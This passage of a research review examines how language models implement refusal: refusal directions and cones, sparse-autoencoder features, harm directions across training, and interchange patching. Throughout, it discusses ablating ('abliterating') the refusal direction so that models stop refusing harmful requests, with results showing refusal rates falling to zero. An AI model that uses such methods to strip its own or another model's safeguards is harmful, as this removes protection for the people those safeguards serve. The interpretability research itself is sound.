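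The search found directions that control refusal with fewer side effects than the difference-in-means direction. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma-2-9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the search's direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the search reduced this loss by about 40 percent on average. Some of the drop in TruthfulQA scores that Arditi and colleagues saw therefore probably came from other information mixed into their direction, and refusal may be more separable than their results suggested.

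The team then looked for cones, which are regions of refusal directions. They searched for several perpendicular directions at once and required every mixture of them with positive weights to control refusal too. With two directions, the cone is the quarter-circle of directions between them. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. In larger cones, more of the sampled directions controlled refusal only weakly, especially in small models. In Gemma-2-2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions.

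Wollschläger and colleagues take the cones as evidence against a single refusal direction, but a single gate could also produce a cone. Suppose a gate makes the model refuse exactly when the first coordinate of an activation exceeds 1.5, and a harmful request has the activation (2, 0). The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, and removing either one reduces the first coordinate to 1, so the model stops refusing. Adding enough of either one to a harmless request makes the model refuse. The same is true of every direction between them, so this one gate produces a cone of refusal directions.

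This simple model also predicts that larger cones work less well. If five perpendicular directions are spread evenly around the gate's direction, removing one of them takes away only a fifth of the signal. The first coordinate falls to 1.6, and the model still refuses.

### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

If two directions are perpendicular, removing one from an activation doesn't change the activation's component along the other. But the removal can still change that component in later activations, because a later layer can use information along one direction to produce output along the other.

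Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then removed each in turn. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

Even if the harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, ablating the refusal direction could change what later layers compute and weaken the harm signal there. Researchers can't rule this out from the angle alone, so they have to measure the harm signal again after the ablation.

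The team therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Directions a and b meet it if, at every layer,

cos(x, a) = cos(x without b, a) and cos(x, b) = cos(x without a, b)

where "x without b" is the activation in a run with b ablated throughout. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere in the network.

Several refusal directions came close to meeting this standard of independence, both from one another and from the difference-in-means direction. Each worked better than a random direction, but those found later were weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, removing several at once had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement. Adversarial text added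 to a request could also reduce the signal along one of the independent directions, so real inputs can change that signal.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal. They have good evidence that several signals contribute, but weaker evidence that the signals act through separate gates. Representationally independent signals don't feed each other, but they could still feed the same gate. In the example above, removing (0.71, 0.71) leaves the component along (0.71, −0.71) unchanged, even though the gate adds the two components. A gate that adds its inputs would also explain why removing several directions works better than removing one.

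The team acknowledges that the searches are also limited because they all aimed at the same target replies. The team had produced these harmful answers and refusals by ablating or adding the difference-in-means direction, so the searches may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, also report that refusal is multidimensional, and nonlinear as well, in six models from three families. They base this on the shape of the activations after reducing them to a few dimensions. That shape can reflect the variety of the prompts, so it is weaker evidence about what controls refusal than an intervention would be.

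### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues derived 11 refusal directions from different kinds of requests, which a model might decline for safety reasons, because it lacks an ability, because the request is unclear, or by mistake. If a single mechanism handled all of these refusals, one might expect the directions to be nearly the same.

In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal directions for different kinds of prompts typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one cluster, while refusals over missing abilities or missing information formed another. These differences are too large to be noise, since directions from separate samples of the same kind of prompt usually had cosines above 0.95. Some of the differences could come from the prompts' topics, because most of the directions were computed with the same pool of harmless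 prompts and differed only in the prompts to be declined.

The directions looked much more alike when used for steering. The test set had 200 prompts in four equal groups: harmful and harmless prompts that the unmodified model refused, and harmful and harmless prompts that it answered. Adding any of the directions increased correct and mistaken refusals together. At the highest settings, accuracy in Gemma stayed between 49 and 51.5 percent for all 11 directions. The direction from incomplete requests had a weaker effect in the other models but was just as unselective. In Qwen-7B, it made the model refuse 50 percent of harmful prompts and 47 percent of harmless ones.

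The agreement at high strength is not very informative, because a model that refuses everything scores 50 percent on this test set. The parallel rise at lower strengths is more interesting. We would expect it if the model refused whenever a single score passed a threshold. Adding the same vector to every prompt would then raise every score, much as lowering the threshold would, regardless of which vector was added.

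But two directions can produce similar refusal rates through different mechanisms. Each might cause 60 refusals, but on different prompts. A better test would compare the order in which the model starts refusing prompts under each direction. If there is only one score, that order should barely change between directions.

Ablation revealed more differences than steering did. Removing the safety direction had left many refusals on other grounds in place. Joad and colleagues also removed each of the 11 directions in turn, along with one built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt, and counted how many refusals in a common test pool disappeared:

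| Source of the ablated direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 1.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Requests for help with crimes | 14.1% | 39.1% | 48.3% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.0% | 17.6% | 1.3% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

The top row is hard to reconcile with the near-elimination of safety refusals in the team's other test, and with the 2024 result. A shared control, however, would produce the contrast between the single-source directions and the mixture. Suppose each direction is an equal blend of a part common to all refusals and a part specific to its own kind, and the specific parts are perpendicular to one another. Any two directions would have a cosine of 0.5, close to what the team measured. Removing one direction would leave half of the common signal. Averaging all 11 would mostly cancel the specific parts,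 so removing the average would leave only a twelfth.

One shared control would produce cosines of about 0.5 if each measurement also picked up something specific to the prompts, so these cosines don't show that the model has 11 controls. The mixture still left 13 to 30 percent of refusals in place, so the shared control probably doesn't account for all refusals.

A single direction may describe correct refusals better than mistaken ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that one leading dimension accounted for more of the variation in activations when models refused harmful requests than when they refused by mistake. Accounting for 80 percent of the variation also took substantially more dimensions for mistaken refusals. This could simply be because the prompts that models refuse by mistake are more varied.

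### Shared features and specific ones

To see what the 11 directions had in common, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set:

activation ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is a direction, and most of the strengths a are zero for any one token. Researchers hope that a feature will represent something more specific than a direction computed by averaging over many prompts.

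For each kind of refusal, the team ranked features by how much more often they were active on prompts that the model correctly refused than on prompts that it correctly answered. A small set of features ranked highly across kinds of refusal, while a larger number ranked highly for only one or a few. Some of these more specific features were associated with a style, such as a short reply saying that the model doesn't understand, or with a domain, such as legal disclaimers. Adding the average of the top 10 features raised correct and mistaken refusals together, as adding the original directions had. Random features had much weaker effects.

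Part of the shared core may represent reasons to refuse as well as the decision to refuse. A language model labeled the features, and many of its labels for the recurring ones concerned harmful requests, illicit content or disinformation. Several features received a harm label on one dataset and a label about the model's abilities on another. These automatic labels are a rough guide to what the features represent.

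Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, identified refusal features for seven types of harm in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Seven features in Gemma and 10 in Llama appeared for every type. Suppressing these shared features prevented more refusals than suppressing the features specific to one type of harm, even when the test used that type. In Llama, suppressing only the specific features had little effect.

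They also found that features for harmful content affect the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features lowered the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as the models' refusals usually do, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Suppressing random features lowered it by 0.06 and 0.04. A gate requires this arrangement, in which many signs of harm lead to a smaller set of refusal features.

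The search method favored that result to some extent, because Yeo and colleagues considered only features close to the refusal direction and would have missed a refusal mechanism that used a quite different one. Joad and colleagues cite later work by Nirmalendu Prakash and others, which found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. An experiment that does not suppress the earlier features would miss these backups.

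### Different kinds of harm

Zhao and colleagues found more variety among harmfulness directions than among refusal directions. This would make sense if refusal were a shared response to many different problems. For example, a request for stolen medical records and a request for a bomb have little in common except that a model should decline both.

However, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, found that the directions for 55 categories of harm were nearly one-dimensional as a set. They trained a probe for each category on Llama-3.1-8B to get its direction. At every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the probe directions' combined squared length, so most pairs must have been very similar.

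This probably overstates how alike the harms are. Each probe learned from only 10 harmful prompts, and the harmless prompts all came from the Alpaca dataset. Any general difference between Alpaca and the harmful prompts, such as style, would affect all 55 probes. Average accuracy on test prompts was 90 percent but fell to 65 percent on prompts from other datasets, as one would expect if the probes had learned a lot about the datasets they were trained on.

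A follow-up test by Shah and colleagues also counts against a one-dimensional harm signal. After they removed each probe's direction, newly trained probes were again highly accurate. Removing all 55 original directions from selected layers hardly changed how often the model replied safely to harmful prompts (91 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent before). Although most of the 55 directions were nearly the same, removing them left harm, or something correlated with it, detectable in other directions.

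In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (June 2026), Maruyama and Pace computed a direction for each of seven kinds of harm at 39 points in the training of OLMo 3 7B, from the untrained network to the finished assistant. The directions never converged on a single direction. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug-related harm stayed fairly close together, hate speech and discrimination were farther away, and privacy was the clearest outlier. Most of this arrangement was in place fairly early in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm.

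Some of the arrangement must come from the prompts, because it was already visible in the untrained network, which had not learned anything about harm. Even before training, the directions also separated harmful from harmless test prompts very well, which Maruyama and Pace attribute to differences in wording between the datasets. On harmful and harmless prompts with matching structure, the untrained network performed near chance and later versions did much better, so the model seems to learn something about harm. It is still unclear how much of the distance between privacy and violence reflects that learning.

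Park and colleagues avoided much of this problem by matching each harmful prompt with a harmless one, such as a plan for growing cannabis in a hidden indoor operation with the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They found that some category directions can change a model's judgment of harm even without the part they share with general harm. Because the prompts were matched, this result is better evidence for several kinds of harm signal than the OLMo cosines are.

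Park and colleagues added each category-specific part at a single layer, where it was perpendicular to the general harm direction, and measured general harm in later layers. Most of these parts increased it by more than random perpendicular directions did. The model therefore seems to combine specific signs of harm into a more general signal as it processes a request. If so, whether harm looks like one direction or many depends partly on the layer.

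Maruyama and Pace also used their directions to steer the finished OLMo assistant. Steering toward harm could make it refuse nearly everything, but steering away from harm reduced refusals only modestly. They suggest that harm is one of several inputs to refusal. The assistant may also have other harm signals, which subtracting one direction would leave intact.

### What many directions mean for the thin gate

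Joad and colleagues conclude that steering reduces a richer structure to a single control, and the steering results alone are weak evidence that refusal is a thin gate. Adding the same vector to the model's activations on every prompt can make it more or less willing to answer, but this can't show how the model tells one prompt from another. Several quite different mechanisms could respond to the added vector in the same way.

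The better evidence for a shared control is that a mixed direction removes most kinds of refusal, and that features common to seven types of harm matter more than the type-specific ones. Along with Park's finding that category signals feed into general harm, these results suggest that many grounds for refusing lead to a small set of refusal features. This supports the gate view as an account of whether a model refuses, but counts against the stronger claim that the gate is a single direction with no information about why the model is refusing.

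The reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B fits even the weaker claim poorly. Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating a direction from the last token of its reasoning stopped no refusals. Ablating a direction averaged over the whole reasoning removed 88 percent of them, but only by making the output incoherent. A model that reasons at length may have more chances to rebuild a decision that ablation disrupted. The funnel could therefore be typical of small chat models that answer immediately, which most of these experiments used.

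The number of independent controls for refusal is also a poor measure of whether refusal is part of a broader concern about harm. Several controls that only trigger refusals would make refusal harder to remove without making it part of such a concern. A control that also shapes the answers a model gives when it doesn't refuse would be evidence of that broader concern. Wollschläger and colleagues were unlikely to find such a control, because their search penalized any direction whose removal changed the model's answers to harmless requests.

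## What remains of a model's harm judgment when refusal is removed

The thin-gate and integration views differ on how much else a model should lose when refusal is removed. The model might keep a harm signal that a probe can detect, correct answers to moral questions, and its usual behavior in unrelated tasks. It could also keep one of these and lose another.

Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests leaves its harm signal nearly unchanged. Ablating the refusal direction is a harder test of whether that signal survives, because the deleted direction could include part of it.

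### Reading harm from refusal-ablated models

Llorente-Saguer compared three versions of each of four small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters): the base model, the chat model and a refusal-ablated copy of the chat model. For each of the 12 resulting models, Llorente-Saguer fitted a harm direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then tested it on other prompts, including 250 harmless ones that resemble harmful prompts.

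The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation). The average across the 12 models was 0.982. Llorente-Saguer puts the difference between refusal-ablated models and their originals at no more than 0.003, although the detailed results show slightly larger gaps in the two Qwen families:

| Chat model | AUROC before ablation | AUROC after | Harmful prompts caught before | Caught after |
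|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.988 | 0.981 | 83% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.979 | 0.974 | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.988 | 0.991 | 86% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.981 | 0.980 | 77% | 74% |

The last two columns show the percentage of harmful prompts a detector would catch if it could wrongly flag only 1 percent of harmless ones. On this stricter measure, ablation lowered the average for these four pairs from 81 to 78 percent. Most of the drop came from Qwen2.5, where the 95 percent interval for the ablated model runs from 46 to 84 percent. That range is wide enough that the model's true detection rate may not have fallen at all. Ablation might weaken the harm signal a little, but it clearly doesn't erase it.

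The surviving signal also seems to be largely the same as before. Directions fitted to the original chat models worked almost as well on the ablated copies as directions fitted to the copies themselves, with an AUROC at most 0.003 lower. The base models scored between 0.970 and 0.987, so most of the signal was there before refusal training, and it is unsurprising that removing something post-training added did not destroy it.

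These scores come from the tokens of the request, without a chat template. The template tokens may be affected much more. In a separate test on the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer deleted the direction found at the last template token from saved activations, then fitted a new harm direction to what was left. The new direction separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before on the request's tokens, but on the last template token the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.78.

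An ablated model may therefore lose much of its harm information at the point where it generates its first word, but keep that information a few tokens earlier. We would expect this if refusal were a simple mechanism triggered by a separate judgment of harm, but also if the model made a single judgment and copied it to a later token. So the surviving information doesn't show whether harm and refusal are separate.

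Some of the surviving signal may also reflect phrasing, because the study fitted its directions to AdvBench and Alpaca prompts and there is no reason to expect ablation to remove a model's knowledge of style. The harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones make it unlikely that the directions detect only alarming words, but they don't rule out an effect from other differences in wording.

### Moral questions before and after ablation

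Moral questions test a model's judgment better than a probe does, because the model has to use its knowledge to answer them.

Reblitz-Richardson gave three chat models 48 multiple-choice moral scenarios before and after removing the refusal direction. The table also shows how often each model refused a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Correct moral answers before | After | Harmful requests refused before | After |
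|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 75% | 79% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 81.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 60.4% | 90% | 47.5% |

OLMo got two more answers right after ablation and Qwen got three fewer, both within the range that removing random directions produced. Both models could still judge the scenarios about as well as before, but they no longer refused any of the harmful requests.

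With only 48 questions, the test could easily miss a small loss. A second experiment on OLMo used 120 questions and a different form of ablation, which removed the direction from the activations at a single layer. Accuracy went from 74.2 to 75.0 percent. This ablation did not stop refusals, but it changed which requests OLMo refused. Of 100 harmful requests, OLMo began to refuse 33 that it had answered and answered 17 that it had refused. Removing any of five random directions changed none of these decisions. Removing the refusal direction therefore changed half of the model's decisions about harmful requests without measurably changing its moral answers, which is further evidence that refusal and moral judgment are separable in OLMo.

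Llama, by contrast, lost seven correct answers, even though the ablation removed only about half of its refusals. The loss is specific to the refusal direction. Removing random directions left accuracy at about 74.7 percent, and doubling their size still left it at 74 percent. Removing a direction for the assistant's tone of voice had no effect either.

Llama's moral answers also got worse before its refusals changed. When Reblitz-Richardson removed only half of the direction's component, Llama answered four fewer moral questions correctly but still refused 90 percent of harmful requests. Since Llama was still refusing, a loss of refusal can't explain the worse answers. The direction itself must carry something that Llama uses to answer moral questions. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to Llama's refusals drawing on broader moral content than OLMo's do.

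The order of the two changes is weaker evidence of which process depends on which. Suppose a clearly harmful request produces a refusal signal of 4, and the model refuses whenever the signal exceeds 1.5. If the signal is halved to 2, the model still refuses. A difficult moral question could be close enough to the boundary between two answers that a much smaller change flips the model's answer. Judgment would then degrade before refusal does, even if both processes lost the same share of their input.

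The damage to Llama's moral answers could also come from the method used to find the refusal direction. Difference-in-means can mix moral content into that direction, whereas the search by Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions with fewer side effects. If using one of these stopped Llama's refusals without damaging its moral answers, the damage would come from a flaw in the original direction. The case that refusal and moral judgment are integrated in Llama would be much stronger if every direction that stopped its refusals also damaged its moral answers.

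Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than worse moral judgment. Llama may have become more likely to approve of whatever it read, or worse at difficult questions in general. Counting mistaken approvals separately from mistaken disapprovals would test the first possibility, and asking it non-moral questions in the same format would test the second.

Probes for moral content remained 100 percent accurate throughout in all three models, including Llama. Probe results alone would have suggested that Llama's moral judgment was undamaged. Llorente-Saguer's small models could have had a similar loss that probes can't detect, so their readable harm signal is only weak evidence that they still judge harm well.

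### Predictions about Polish stocks

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for changes in models' behavior on a task with no obvious connection to harm or refusal, comparing Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with refusal-ablated copies. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a stock's price would rise or fall. Each made five predictions for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models. For each decision, an original and its ablated copy read the same analyst briefs and debate transcript.

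Fafuła chose this task because weekly stock movements are almost impossible to predict, so a consistent difference between two models reflects a leaning rather than skill. The original models never refused to make a prediction, so there were no refusals for ablation to remove.

The ablated copies were more optimistic than their originals, choosing "up" more often by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. They also chose "up" more often in falling markets, by 9.0 and 10.3 points, so they weren't simply following a rising market more closely. None of the models predicted prices better than a coin flip.

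After ablation, average reported confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Each model also had to write one sentence against its own decision. In both families, the ablated copies wrote longer sentences with fewer words of doubt.

These side effects are poor evidence that the models lost a concern about harm. Predicting that a stock will rise doesn't hurt anyone, so a concern about harm would give a model no reason to prefer "down". Gemma also became slightly less confident after ablation. A less cautious model should be more confident, so this is evidence against the idea that ablation removed a general caution that includes concern about harm.

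Fafuła acknowledges that the models may just have become more positive about everything. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues give some reason to suspect this, because adding the refusal direction pushed models toward "No" even when that was the wrong answer. If the direction generally favors negative answers, removing it could make models favor "up" for the same reason that it makes them favor "Sure". It would therefore also help to know what kind of mistakes Llama made on the moral scenarios.

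The study had no random-direction control, so the shift could come from altering the models at all rather than from removing refusal. All the ablated copies came from one supplier, which Llorente-Saguer also used. Such copies can differ from their originals by accident. For example, the ablated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the instructions, so Fafuła had to discard the first run and repeat it with the correct template.

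Ablating the refusal direction can also make a model worse at solving problems. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models on difficult math, science and reasoning problems before and after ablation. With two exceptions, the scores fell, typically by 5 to 30 percent of their original value. Arditi and colleagues found much smaller changes, but they used easier tests and models that answer without reasoning first. The later study also computed its direction from the models' written reasoning, where a difference between harmful and harmless prompts could easily include more than refusal.

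Ablating refusal causes more side effects than the 2024 results suggested, but side effects alone don't show that refusal is part of an integrated concern about harm. To support that, they would have to impair behavior that depends on recognizing harm, and of these results only the change in Llama's moral answers comes close.

### Pretraining that makes refusal harder to remove

How easily refusal comes out may depend on how a model first learned about harm. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model. The versions came from an earlier project that had varied how the training text handled harmful material. One version learned from unfiltered text and another only from text that a classifier had rated safe. Other versions added some of the following:

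- unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones
- tags that mark text as harmful or safe
- dialogues in which an assistant refuses

The team gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after ablation, and had ChatGPT-5 classify the replies as refusals or not. The version with filtering and rewritten passages refused the most harmful prompts before ablation but lost many of those refusals afterward. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues reduced the loss, and the version that combined everything lost the fewest refusals. All versions refused few harmless prompts, both before and after ablation.

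Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the combination spreads safety cues across the model's internal representations, so removing one direction leaves more of them in place. If so, easily removed refusal is a result of common training methods and is not inevitable in language models. The version with filtering and rewritten passages also shows that refusing often is not the same as still refusing after a direction is removed.

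However, refusals may have survived partly because the ablation was weak. Before looking for the main direction of variation, the team subtracted the harmful average from the harmful activations and the harmless average from the harmless ones. This removes the difference between the averages, which difference-in-means uses to find the refusal direction. For example, if harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless prompts average (1, 1), both groups average (0, 0) after the subtraction. The direction found afterward describes how prompts vary within each group, and it may have little to do with refusal.

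The team's Qwen3 result adds to this concern. Their ablation removed no refusals from the model, while another study that ablated a refusal direction in Qwen3-8B reported the expected loss of refusals. All the SmolLM2 versions went through the same procedure, so comparing them is still somewhat informative, but the procedure may have missed the refusal direction by more in some versions than in others.

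The study measured refusals, not judgments of harm, so even a stronger ablation would not show whether safety pretraining produces a broader concern about harm. A model could keep refusing because it has several narrow refusal mechanisms, each trained by a different kind of data. To show a broader concern, researchers would need to find that models whose refusals are harder to remove also avoid harm in other ways.

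### What a surviving judgment shows

OLMo and Qwen fit the thin-gate view well. They no longer refused anything in the test set but kept their moral answers, so whatever produced the refusals was not needed to judge the scenarios. Llama fits the integration view better, though the ablated direction may have contained moral content that its refusals don't need.

Ablation could also have preserved the model's judgment but cut a real link between that judgment and its conduct, as surgery seems to have done to E.V.R. Checking the model before ablation can show whether there was such a link. Reblitz-Richardson did this for OLMo and found that the unmodified model complied 77 percent of the time when it had understood the moral content of a request and 73 percent of the time when it had not. If understanding had restrained OLMo, it should have complied less often when it understood. There was apparently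 not much of a link to cut, at least for this measure of understanding. Ablation then raised compliance with borderline requests from 75 to 100 percent in OLMo, from 90 to 100 percent in Qwen and from 70 to 95 percent in Llama.

But all of these figures measure whether a model will do what someone asks. A judgment of harm could stop affecting that decision and still affect many others. For example, a refusal-ablated model helping to plan a factory might still recommend the design that keeps waste out of the river. Stock predictions can't test for this influence because neither answer harms anyone, and moral questions can't because they elicit only the model's opinions.

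The missing test is whether refusal-ablated models still avoid harm in tasks where refusal is not at issue. Letting models leave a conversation is a partial test. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) did this and compared how often models left with how often they refused. If an ablated model left harmful conversations more often than harmless ones, its behavior would still depend on harmfulness in some way. But leaving is another way to decline. It is also uncommon, with a median rate of 3.9 percent for open models on the study's main set of test situations, so detecting a change takes many conversations.

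*Principled Under Pressure* comes closer to what is needed. Its scenarios give a model a job and have it choose one action from a short list, so it has to act and has nothing to refuse. In some scenarios, the tempting action harms a person who isn't present. Each scenario also has a version without the temptation, and in a separate conversation the model says which action is right. The study did not alter any model's internal activity. In unmodified OLMo, it found no sign that the model stuck to its judgment more often when the tempting action would hurt someone, but it could only have detected a difference of about 40 percentage points or more.

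Researchers could run the same scenarios on a model before and after ablating its refusal direction, with ablation of a random direction as a control. If refusal only blocks responses to harmful requests, the ablated model should choose harmful actions about as often as the original did. If refusal is part of a broader concern about harm, it should choose them more often. Asking the model separately which action is right would help explain any increase. If the ablated model chose more harmful actions but still called them wrong, ablation would have disconnected its judgment from its actions. If it began to call them right, ablation would have removed some of the judgment itself.

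The scenarios would also have to control for the optimism that Fafuła found. If the harmful action is usually to agree to a proposal, a model that has only become more positive will appear to give less weight to harm. Agreeing should therefore protect the third party in half of the scenarios.

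## What information the refusal decision uses

A refusal can be easy to remove even if it depends on a detailed assessment of the request. To find out what a model uses when it decides to refuse, researchers have to change the information that goes into the decision while leaving the refusal mechanism intact.

Refusal should respond only to a narrow sign of harm if it is a thin gate, but to the model's wider moral judgment if it is an integrated concern. Reblitz-Richardson tested this most directly, by tracking when moral content and refusal appear during training and then swapping moral content between matched requests.

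### When moral content and refusal form

Reblitz-Richardson followed moral content through 25 stages of OLMo-3's training, using three directions, each derived from a different collection of moral and neutral text: short stories about people's choices, fables, and everyday statements about conduct. After 1,000 training steps, the directions already had a cosine of 0.869 with their final pretraining versions, and this later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757, and the later stages of post-training barely changed them.

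Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests in the base model and compared it with the refusal direction in the finished assistant. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, about twice what chance would easily produce for activations with this spread, so the base model had only a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the precursor stabilized but moved no closer to the later refusal direction.

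Comparing 0.999 with 0.155 exaggerates the difference, because the first figure covers only pretraining, while the second, for refusal, spans post-training. Over that same span, the moral directions have a cosine of 0.757, still far above 0.155.

The choice of token may also contribute. Reblitz-Richardson measured moral content across the words of a text but measured refusal at a template token, and pretraining does little to teach a base model what that token is for. Post-training might therefore change almost any direction found at that token, including directions unrelated to refusal.

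*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) provides other evidence on timing, without comparing two directions, from Ai2's OLMo checkpoints. The base model rarely refused, and removing its difference-in-means direction had a negligible effect. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the selected harmful prompts and had a working refusal direction. Later training stages mostly preserved that direction, though removing it had a larger effect after those stages.

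*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* compared 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that in every pair, the chat model's MLP layers supported refusal more strongly. Post-training also moved this activity toward the output, and the share in the last quarter of the network rose from 23 to 64 percent in the median model. The increase in strength remained in the six pairs where the researchers gave both models the same input and measured them at the same position.

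These results make it likely that post-training builds most of the refusal mechanism after the model has learned about harm and morality. They don't show what information the mechanism uses.

### Swapping moral content between requests

Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching to test what information the refusal decision uses. The experiment on OLMo-3 used 42 pairs of requests that are worded similarly but differ morally. For example, one request might ask for help stealing from an employer and the other for help managing the employer's money honestly.

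The experiment copied activity from one request into the model's run on the paired request, at the template token where the reply becomes fixed. It then measured how far this shifted the refusal signal and another internal signal, which separates approving from disapproving moral judgments.

Copying everything gives the full effect of the swap. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the swap with only the part of the activity that lies along a few moral directions, and calculated

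transfer = effect of copying k moral directions / effect of copying everything

If the full swap moves the refusal signal by 10 units and copying three directions moves it by 2.7, the transfer is 0.27. The directions came from comparing moral and neutral text, and the number of directions, k, increased from 1 to 16.

| Moral directions copied | Moral judgment transferred | Refusal transferred | 95% interval for refusal |
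|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

As more moral directions were swapped, moral judgment kept changing, while refusal stopped changing after three. Random directions transferred almost nothing. Copying only the harm direction transferred 0.33 of the refusal effect, slightly more than copying all 16 moral directions. This is possible because much of the harm direction lies outside the moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals are based on a sign of harm and not on most of the moral content used in its judgments.

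The pattern is suggestive, but the experiment is too small to establish it firmly. Reblitz-Richardson gives one interval, for the overall difference between the judgment and refusal transfers. The estimate is 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. According to a planning calculation made before the experiment, settling the question would take about 140 pairs.

The refusal curve was flat in both the original 23 pairs and a replication with 19 new ones, though the new pairs alone were inconclusive. The judgment figures come from pairs that all the analyses share, so the replication added information only about refusal.

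The conclusion that refusal uses harm is also stronger than the results support. The harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, and the 16 moral directions for a quarter. Even if these effects didn't overlap and could simply be added, more than 40 percent of what moves OLMo's refusal signal would come from something else. The rest could come from other harm signals, which would fit the evidence that harm is detectable along many directions, or from topic or wording, because the two requests in a pair can't be identical. The experiment is therefore better evidence that refusal makes little use of broad moral content than that it depends on one harm signal.

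OLMo is an unusual model for studying refusal because it often fails to refuse. In a series of requests with steadily worse intent, it refused only about 17 percent of those at the worst level. A model that responded to bad intent would have refused more of them, so this behavior is consistent with a refusal decision that uses a narrow range of information. But the low refusal rate also means that most of the evidence comes from small changes in an internal signal, not from changed replies.

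Another experiment on OLMo suggests that moral judgment and refusal are not completely separate. Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgment direction at one layer and gave the model 100 harmful requests. The number it refused rose from 62 to 74, and no request changed from a refusal to an answer. Removing any of five random directions changed nothing. The judgment direction may carry moral information that normally makes OLMo more willing to answer, or it may lie close to some other part of the refusal mechanism. If only borderline requests changed, a small disturbance near the threshold would be a plausible explanation, but Reblitz-Richardson has not checked this.

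### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Refusal depends on much more moral content in Llama-3.1-8B than in OLMo. When Reblitz-Richardson copied the moral directions at layer 12, 0.85 of the refusal effect and 0.79 of the judgment effect transferred in Llama, compared with 0.43 and 0.53 in OLMo. Llama's harm direction alone transferred 0.59.

If Llama represents harm along several directions, the moral directions that drive its refusals might still have been part of that representation. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by building sets of up to four harm directions and measuring how much of the relevant moral content they captured. The sets captured about 14 to 21 percent, less than the 24 percent captured by four directions built from positive and negative sentiment. So Llama's refusals seem to use moral content that these harm directions don't represent.

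Llama also shows that the angle between two directions reveals little about what a decision uses. In the swap, Llama's refusals depended on moral content far more than OLMo's did, even though its refusal and judgment directions are at least as separate by angle, with a cosine of 0.08 at the template token compared with 0.10 in OLMo.

One reason may be that Llama settles on a refusal before the layer where researchers usually measure it. At layer 16, copying in the content of a harmful request still strengthened Llama's refusal signal, but copying in harmless content no longer weakened it, as it had in earlier layers. OLMo's signal could still fall at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that early commitment, combined with a broad moral input, explains why removing the refusal direction damaged Llama's moral answers and not OLMo's. The choice of layer therefore matters. Reblitz-Richardson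 chose layer 12 because Llama had not yet committed there, but other layers would also have met that condition.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 0.54 of the refusal effect transferred with 16 moral directions, compared with 0.38 with the harm direction alone, so Qwen's refusals probably use more than one sign of harm. The gap between refusal and judgment was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25. With only 19 pairs, this doesn't settle whether refusal uses as much moral content as judgment does or somewhat less.

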